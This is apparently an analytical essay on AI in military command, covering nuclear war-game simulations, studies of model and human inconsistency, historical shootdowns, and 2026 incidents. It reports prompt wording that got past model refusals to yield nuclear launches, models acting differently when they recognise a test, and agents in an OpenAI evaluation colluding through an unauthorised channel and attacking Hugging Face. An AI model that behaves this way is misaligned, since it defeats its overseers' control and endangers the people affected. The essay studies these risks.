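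Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning the board game, it launched in 40% of runs in English. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese and the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. A commander couldn't easily guess that such an instruction would matter so much.

Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore show what the models did when the wording got around those refusals, not what they would recommend to someone who asked directly. That the wording could get around them is still a weakness, because an official could reword a request in the same way.

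### Whether play predicts conduct in command

There is a good argument for taking simulations of language models more seriously than war games with human players. An officer in a war game knows that nobody will die. A model advising a real government would receive a written briefing, and a researcher could in principle test it with exactly the same text. If the settings were also the same, each possible answer would be as likely in the test as in real use.

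No researcher has the text that a model would be given in a real crisis. It would probably be long, dull and contradictory, with sensor reports that disagree and diplomatic cables that arrive late. Payne's scenarios state the stakes in capital letters and tell the model that hesitation means annihilation. A model may respond to this as it would to fiction. Recognising a test seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave better in the blackmail experiment, but recognising a strategy game could make a model behave worse, because launching a missile in a game is usually harmless and often wins. So it isn't clear whether these simulations overstate or understate the danger.

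Human players face no real stakes either. People often destroy cities with nuclear weapons in computer strategy games, and nobody treats this as evidence of how they would behave as president. Lamparth's experts took their task more seriously, but they too knew that the carrier was imaginary. It is fair to compare the experts with models as players, but the comparison doesn't show how either would behave in command.

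Some researchers instead compare the models with leaders in historical crises, who faced real stakes. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) matches the actions in its simulation to categories in a database of international crises, and compares the models with governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Payne also calls his models' use of nuclear weapons "remarkably high" by historical standards. But the leaders in those crises had staff, allies and weeks of private diplomacy, and no rule awarded them territory for escalating further than their opponents. Differences between them and the models may come from the situation rather than the decision-maker.

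Simulations are better at showing that a particular change affects a model's decisions than at estimating how often the model would launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate of 93% probably wouldn't carry over to a real command post. But the rise from 40% to 93% after one added instruction is a good reason to use many versions of the same briefing when testing any system intended for a command post.

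## How often models and people decide the same case differently

In Touchent's board game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs from a winning position and held back in the rest. An officer who consulted it once would have received one of those answers without knowing that the other was also common. Human advisers also change their minds about the same case from one week to the next. Researchers have measured this inconsistency in both models and people, but rarely in comparable ways.

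### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Commander A erred at random in 1% of alarms, and Commander B erred every time one recognisable pattern appeared. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked in effect which of the two language models resemble. They split a model's error into bias squared plus variance, and called variance's share of the total its error-incoherence:

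error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, all its error is scatter.

Suppose a model has to judge a false alarm, and scores 1 when it wrongly reports an attack and 0 when it doesn't. If it is wrong in 10% of attempts, its average score is 0.1, so its bias squared is 0.01 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Variance makes up 90% of the total error of 0.10, so the error-incoherence is 90%. A model that is wrong in 90% of attempts has the same variance, but its bias squared is 0.81, so its error-incoherence is only 10%. On a single yes-or-no question, error-incoherence is always one minus the error rate, so the more accurate model is rated more "incoherent".

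By this measure, Commander A scores 99% and Commander B scores 0%, although they make the same number of errors. A commander who erred at random on one alarm in a million would score 99.9999%. A high incoherence score can therefore come from a nearly perfect record, even though the word suggests confused thinking.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models in several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. They used squared error for the software repairs, as in the example above, and a measure based on logarithms for multiple choice, where two other measures gave similar results. They did the work in the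 summer of 2025, so the models are no longer current.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from scatter. Hägele and colleagues call this their "most robust finding". This is partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer group were more scattered.

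*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that result. A long argument can make a plausible case for more of the possible answers to a question than a short one, which may justify only one or two. The pattern would then come from the questions, and any reasoner might show it. This is a good objection to claims about the cause, but it matters less to an officer, who could still treat unusually long reasoning as a reason to ask again.

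Averaging a model's repeated answers to the same question reduces their scatter. In a test with o4-mini, researchers averaged the probabilities from up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change. In the false-alarm example, averaging nine independent answers would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. But this works only for advice, because actions such as firing a missile can't be averaged.

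Model size had no consistent effect on how scattered the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were less scattered than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or slightly more scattered on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Wrong answer keys could explain some of the result on easy questions, because a good model that answers correctly will be marked wrong every time, and the calculation will count this as bias rather than scatter. Hägele and colleagues assumed that there were no wrong keys.

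The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their systematic error in finding that point (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistency in reaching it (variance).

### Objections to extending this to superintelligence

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If that held for a superintelligence, it would weaken the capability argument, because a system that erred in a different direction each time could hardly carry out a long plan against its guards.

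RobertM disputed this step in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the total is so small that the model could be formidably competent, and the ratio alone does not show what it would use that competence for. He also objected that the small models in the mathematical-surface experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.

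Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that RobertM's imaginary model would still be a much better one to face, since any goal it had not been trained to pursue would vary between copies and over time. He also defended the extrapolation, because trends measured on small models have often continued in very large ones and he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. That policy is reasonable in general, but it requires a steady trend, and the effect of model size in this study changed with the difficulty of the question. Another co-author conceded, in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and the team then revised its summary.

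The most serious limitation, which the paper describes, is that researchers can measure bias only where they know the right answer, because bias is distance from a target. If developers train a system towards the wrong target, a more capable system will hit that target more reliably. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate as the other errors shrank. Wiener's war-gaming machine, which wins on points but sacrifices the nation, would show no error when judged by its points. A model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would look equally good.

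There is fairly strong evidence that the models of 2025 often failed on long tasks by making errors that varied from one attempt to the next. It does little to establish whether a superintelligence would have a wrong goal.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, has many more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

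The agents attempted each task five times. If *p* is the proportion of attempts that succeed, the outcome consistency for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. One that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because this part of the measure deliberately ignores how good the agent is.

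Accuracy does not measure this difference. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of completing each task, so it scores 0.04. A manager can give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but can't do the same for the second because it could fail any of them.

Five attempts at a task measure consistency only roughly. An agent with a 90% chance of success will succeed all five times in 59% of cases, and so appear perfectly consistent. On average, its measured consistency score will be about 0.71, when the true value is 0.64. The error would be much more serious for a fault that appears once in 10,000 attempts, because five attempts would almost always miss it.

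Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so they vary more between attempts. Most agents still performed well when a tool failed or returned data in a new format, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. This sensitivity to wording would be a problem in a command system because officers under pressure won't all phrase a question the same way.

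Newer models improved more in other ways. They were better calibrated and broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained common. The researchers left rule-breaking out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

A model can become better calibrated and still be unable to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, a system that gives every alarm a 0.1% chance of being real is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the real one. Rabanser and colleagues measured the ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones separately from calibration. It generally improved in customer service. On the general tasks it did not improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

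They tested only one way of connecting each model to its tools, and another language model judged the rule-breaking. The results therefore cover particular agents doing two kinds of office work, neither of which resembles responding to a missile warning.

### Free-text advice in a military crisis

An earlier study by Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave models a task closer to command. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* adapted the Taiwan crisis scenario that Lamparth's experts had played and asked five models to advise the president in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the results don't describe current systems.

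Each model answered the same prompt 20 times, which gives 190 pairs of answers. Another program scored how much the two answers in each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, the researchers first ran the program on texts they had altered in known ways. The average score was 0.08 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when they rearranged sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning. They took 0.25 as a cautious threshold for a real difference in meaning.

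All five models' answers varied more than differences in wording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency, but wording still did not account for all of it. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning at a temperature of zero produced about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2. Replacing the names of the countries with colours made little difference.

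Two answers can differ enough to get a high score even when both are cautious. One pair from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first answer proposed talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for the time being. The second proposed a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million to speed up automated defences, and permission to use flares and other non-lethal means. Shrivastava and colleagues measured variation in advice, and an open question about a crisis may have several sensible answers.

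### How much professionals disagree

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected evidence that professionals' judgments vary far more than their employers assume. Their main tool is the noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same cases independently. The audit measures only how much the judgments differ, so it can be done without knowing the correct answers.

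In an audit at an insurance company, underwriters set premiums for the same invented customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the pair's average, equivalent to one underwriter setting $9,500 and the other $16,700. Among staff who estimated the cost of claims, the typical difference was 43%.

The book also discusses a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and the standard deviation between judges in the same case was 3.4 years. This variation had two sources. Judges differed in their average severity, with a standard deviation of 2.4 years, and in which cases they treated more harshly, also with a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The two parts add as squares (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²), so making every judge equally severe on average would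 have removed only half of the variance.

Most of this is disagreement between people. It is fairer to compare repeated runs of one model with one person judging the same case twice. The book calls the variation between such judgments occasion noise. In one example it gives, software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

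In a stricter test, Bradford Ulery and colleagues (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that each had judged about seven months before. Examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive". In the first round, some examiners had wrongly matched prints from different people. None repeated that error when they saw the same pair again, though there were only four such cases. Examiners repeated 30% of the errors in which they had decided that prints from the same person did not match.

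So the worst errors in this study were like Commander A's, and a second opinion, even from the same examiner, had a good chance of catching them. About a third of the missed matches were more like Commander B's, so neither commander's pattern of errors fits people in general.

### Formulas against experts

If people vary this much, a rule that always gives the same answer to the same case has an advantage even when it is simple. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared expert judgment with a formula or other fixed rule. The predictions were about health and human behaviour, such as diagnoses, recovery and success in training. On average, the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate, and more experience did not close the experts' gap. The mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis,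 and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a simple formula that predicted the clinician's own judgments. On average, the formulas diagnosed the patients slightly better than the clinicians did, partly because the formulas were more consistent. Each formula reproduced its clinician's habits, including the bad ones, but not the day-to-day variation in the clinician's judgments.

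This is probably the best evidence for giving machines some part in command, and most of it predates language models. But a language model that gives a different answer on every run lacks the consistency that gave Goldberg's formulas their advantage. The 136 studies also concerned outcomes that occur often enough to build and test a formula, whereas nuclear attacks are too rare for either.

Formulas also have a well-known weakness, which is that they can miss unusual facts that change the answer. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Petrov knew a fact of this kind, that his satellite system was new and poorly tested. But experts may also see exceptions where there are none, and overruling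 the formula for a bad reason can make the prediction worse.

### Error rates under stress

Engineers developed human reliability analysis to estimate how often operators of nuclear power stations will fail. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote its standard reference, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The handbook estimates that a control-room team has a 10% chance of failing to diagnose an abnormal event within ten minutes, a 1% chance within twenty and a 0.1% chance within thirty. If the same curve held for missile warnings, which nobody has shown, cutting the available time from thirty minutes to ten would make failure a hundred times as likely.

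The handbook suggests an error rate of 25% for an experienced operator diagnosing a problem under extreme, life-threatening stress. SPAR-H (2005), a later method from the same regulator, starts with a 1% error rate for diagnosis and multiplies it by 10 if there is barely enough time and by 5 if stress is extreme. When both conditions apply, the error rate is 50%.

These numbers are less exact than they look, because they rest largely on expert judgment, with limited data from plants, simulators and military emergencies. The handbook gives wide margins of uncertainty. Its 10% figure is also far above the 0.6% of alarms that American missile-warning officers took beyond the first conference from 1977 to 1983. But all of those alarms were false, so officers who dismissed every one would have had a perfect record.

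In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann treat two people who work closely together as partly dependent. If each has a 1% error rate and their dependence is high, the probability that the second misses the first one's error is (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 50%. The chance that both fail is then about 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% it would be if their errors were independent. Identical copies of a program with a built-in flaw are even worse at catching each other's errors, because they all share the flaw.

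### Why the figures do not form a ranking

Converting the human and AI results to one scale would not make them directly comparable, because the studies repeated different things. For example, if a decision has two possible outcomes and an examiner repeats 90% of decisions, the consistency formula that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents would give the examiner a score of 2 × 0.9 − 1, or 0.80.

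| Study | What stayed the same | What changed between judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues, multiple choice | Model and question | The random numbers and the example questions shown first |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Model and task | Small computing effects, plus ordinary randomness in reasoning models |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, main test | Model and crisis | The random choice of words |
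| Ulery and colleagues | Examiner and prints | About seven months |
| Insurance audit | Customer file | The underwriter |

The scores also differ in what counts as a change. An agent that fails a task in five different ways has perfect outcome consistency, while an examiner who moves from "match" to "inconclusive" is counted as changing a decision. The audit has no right answer for the premiums, so it can measure their scatter but not their bias.

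Repeat tests are harder to interpret for people than for models, because a model can start each run with no memory of the last. A general who sees the same crisis twice will either remember it or, by the time the memory has faded, have changed in other ways, such as being older or better rested. Part of what a test records as human inconsistency may also be learning, which employers want. Over the same seven months, a model would receive software updates and might be replaced, but the laboratory tests leave out these changes.

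The stakes also differ. The underwriters and judges knew their cases were invented, and no agent risks dying in a war it recommends. Fear might make a leader more careful or worse at thinking, and the measurements here don't show which.

The evidence shows that human professionals are not consistent enough to serve as a fixed standard for judging machines, and that software is not automatically consistent either. Ranking the two would require giving both the same cases, with the same information and the same amount of time.

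### Strong average play with a hidden weakness

A model could match people's decisions on every ordinary case and still have the failures that matter most in a conflict, where an opponent chooses the case. The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any person. Their program learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo.

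The attacker won nearly every game against KataGo, although it played Go badly and lost to human amateurs. It had learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur player studied the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. In later work, the researchers tested several defences, including further training against such attacks, but new attackers could still beat the improved programs.

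A record of thousands of KataGo's ordinary games would have shown almost no errors. In the ring positions it erred almost every time, so its errors were the same kind as Commander B's. This shows that a program can play better than any human on average and still make a blunder that a competent amateur can provoke at will. But KataGo is a narrow game program, and its flaw doesn't show that a language model has a similar one in judging missile tracks.

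An enemy who stole a copy of an AI command system could practise on it in private and keep the winning method secret until the attack. People have exploitable habits too, but an enemy can't practise millions of times on an unchanging copy of a president, and a president who has fallen for a trick once will probably look out for it.

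## What happened when automated systems entered real operations

KataGo chooses its moves alone, but people on warships and in command posts work with software, and they can misread a correct display or act on a wrong one. Official inquiries into shootdowns in 1988 and 2003 found both kinds of mistake and described them in enough detail to separate the machine's errors from the crew's.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

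On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew identify and attack them. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The captain, Will Rogers, fired about seven minutes later.

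Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's statements with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members had told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That crew member had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner moved on. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked well. He thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" among a crew already expecting an attack may have played a major part.

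The decisive errors were the crew's, but the ship's design made one of them easier to make. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to compare altitude readings on a small display during a gun battle. Later analysts also pointed out that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who looked up the old number would have read the American aircraft's altitude instead.

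David Carlson, commanding the frigate USS Sides nearby, followed the same airliner and rightly judged at the time that it was no threat. It is less clear that a fully automatic ship would have done so, because Aegis measured height and speed correctly but left people to decide whether an aircraft was hostile.

### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery armed with the Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The first mistake was in the software. The British board of inquiry found that it had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, and the battery lacked the communications link that would have given it a wider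 picture of the air traffic. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. When crews accepted wrong classifications, they were following their training.

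The board also described a base-rate problem much like the one behind Petrov's doubt. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With as many as 60 batteries monitoring the airspace, there were millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. A system that erred only once in a million observations, which would be superb reliability for most software, would still be expected to misidentify two friendly aircraft in two million observations.

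More trust in the Aegis data might have saved the airliner, while less trust in the Patriot classification might have saved the Tornado, so telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, could not have prevented both accidents. The crews needed a quick way to tell which readings were likely to be wrong, and nobody had given them one.

Better computers haven't removed the problem. On 22 December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a chain of earlier problems. Navy investigators nevertheless judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025). They found that he had lost awareness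 of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it.

Commentators sometimes blame the machine before anyone has established that it was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* warned about AI while an investigation was still pending. Most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was to blame.

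### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a chatbot that controlled no weapon apparently helped send American forces after a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulated across the military had identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

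Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises CNN's account of how this happened. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Shortly before the planned operation, they examined it more closely, found that AI had helped produce it, and halted the operation.

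This story comes entirely from unnamed sources. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Two described armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. The most quoted line, that the report "almost started a war", is one source's opinion. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to CNN's questions.

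American intelligence was also wrong about a Chinese cargo in 1993, when no chatbot was involved. The United States claimed that the container ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the two countries came nowhere near war. That is a reason to be cautious about the "almost started a war" claim, although the Yinhe dispute left weeks for diplomacy and an armed boarding in wartime would not. One of CNN's sources complained that AI lets people reach bad ideas faster.

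If CNN's account is right, the chatbot made the original error and the analyst failed to check it. The officers who received the report could not allow for a chatbot's mistakes because they didn't know that anyone had used one. If several headquarters found the report convincing, their agreement was no better as evidence than the agreement of the three screens at NORAD in 1979, since every headquarters was reading the same text.

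Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that it is unclear from CNN's story why officials looked again. If they always check the source of a report before boarding a ship, the safeguard worked, much as the sensor checks did at NORAD. If someone merely happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She remembers plenty of bad intelligence officers from before AI who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

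### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and help plan the attacks.

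Most of what is known about what went wrong in the targeting process comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. The site had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed that walls, separate entrances and a playground had since been added, and an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that also found a missed note and unconnected systems.

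Bloomberg's sources also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the White House's demand for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Some personnel at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that finding flaws in the intelligence is not its responsibility and that nothing shows its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that a useful check was missing, but not that the existing software malfunctioned.

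This evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. The idea is plausible, because press reports had described Maven as generating and ranking targets during the campaign. But the New Indian Express points out that no report has established that an AI system independently decided on the attack, and the head of Central Command has said publicly that people make the final decisions. Military Times found that the government still had not said whether a person had verified this target.

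An outdated database can cause such a disaster without AI. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that databases meant to prevent such errors still listed the embassy at its old address, and that the strike had gone ahead despite an intelligence officer's doubts. Minab closely resembles this case. In 2026, AI probably let planners handle far more targets and made them feel that someone or something had already checked them.

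The number of targets matters even if the checks are good. At a hypothetical error rate of one seriously wrong, unnoticed target record in 1,000, a force that strikes 1,000 targets would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one wrong place. Singer puts the American total for the first four weeks at more than 10,000 targets, which would mean about ten wrong strikes at the same rate. Neither the real error rate nor the rate for slower, manual targeting is public.

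Little more has come out since October. In the middle of that month, unnamed sources said the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official maintained that the investigation was still going on. The Pentagon does not seem to have released the findings since the vote. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain language intended to force their release.

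Three senior Democratic senators also asked for inspectors general to investigate Minab and the Chinese ship. Their letter relied on press reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released doesn't independently establish either failure. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 21 October 2026) reported findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month of the Minab strike, though nobody has shown that a full staff would have prevented the strike.

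### Who accepts a machine's answer

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Keating calls the ship report a textbook example, which fits the analyst but not the officers who didn't know a machine was involved. He also links automation bias to the observation that people cause a growing share of errors as systems become more automated. That share can grow without anyone becoming more trusting. Suppose equipment causes 90 errors a year and people cause 10. If automation removes 80 of the equipment errors and people behave as before, the human share rises from 10% to 50%.

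In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for the bias by comparing how people did the same task with and without a machine's advice. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some received a recommendation they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied the adviser's supposed competence and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

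People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overrate themselves. Participants' decisions also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in their own judgment and how the adviser's competence was described.

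If officers behave the same way, a short course on AI could make matters worse by moving them from suspicion to misplaced trust. But the participants were members of the public looking at aircraft on a screen, with no lives at stake. The study also shows how reliance varied with knowledge, not that teaching people changes it. Several of CNN's sources did think younger analysts were too quick to trust AI tools, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Their observation was about age, though, which doesn't show how much an analyst knows about AI.

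Pressure to work fast can turn even a knowledgeable reviewer's check into a formality. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members and was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. The Israeli army has disputed the magazine's account. Reviewers who approve everything delay decisions and can be blamed for mistakes, but they don't reduce the machine's error rate.

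### AI agents that exceeded their authority

The chatbot and Maven gave people information to act on, but in July 2026 AI agents acted by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, during an OpenAI evaluation of their hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

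METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's technical report. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

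The way the failure spread is perhaps what would trouble a military commander most. If 700 officers had joined an unauthorised attack, each would have had to overcome their own doubts. Agents built on similar models may share a weakness, and these agents could also influence each other, so they were nothing like 700 independent safeguards. Their owner took a week to work out what they had done, which would be far too long in a nuclear crisis.

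The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that share is roughly 4% to 15%. Treating the 19 actions as separate cases would exaggerate the evidence, because several came from the same run. The 8% figure also would not apply to agents doing other tasks with different tools.

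OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. An unreleased model can still cause harm, since the Hugging Face attack happened during testing.

Incidents like these prove that something can happen, but not how often it does. Calculating a rate for attacks like the one on Hugging Face would require knowing how many comparable evaluations had taken place and how many smaller breaches went unnoticed or undisclosed. One attack in 100 such evaluations would be alarming, while one in a million would suggest a rare fault. The record of military cases is also incomplete. A false report that almost causes a boarding makes the news, but false reports that everyone still believes do not, and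 neither do analysts' mistakes that an AI tool corrects.

### Delegation or advice

Singer predicts that no leader will delegate a nuclear launch, partly because of leaders' pride. He also argues that armed forces have little use for AI in that role. In the war with Iran, they needed it to find and track small moving targets among huge numbers of objects. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance, so software that finds hard-to-spot targets adds little. A democratic leader who proposed automating launches would also face a public outcry, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

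Singer is probably right about formal delegation, at least for now. But he also thinks a leader weighing a nuclear strike is equally unlikely to ask an AI system for advice. One reader of his essay objected that a president with access to the best adviser in history would surely ask its opinion, if only as one among many. The same reader thought retaliation might be easier to automate than a first strike, and cited the Soviet Dead Hand.

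The Chinese ship raises a further difficulty for Singer, though he could not have known about it when he wrote in June. Public distrust of AI offers little protection if people can't tell which information came from it. A president who despised chatbots and never consulted one could still have read the false report, because it looked like ordinary intelligence.

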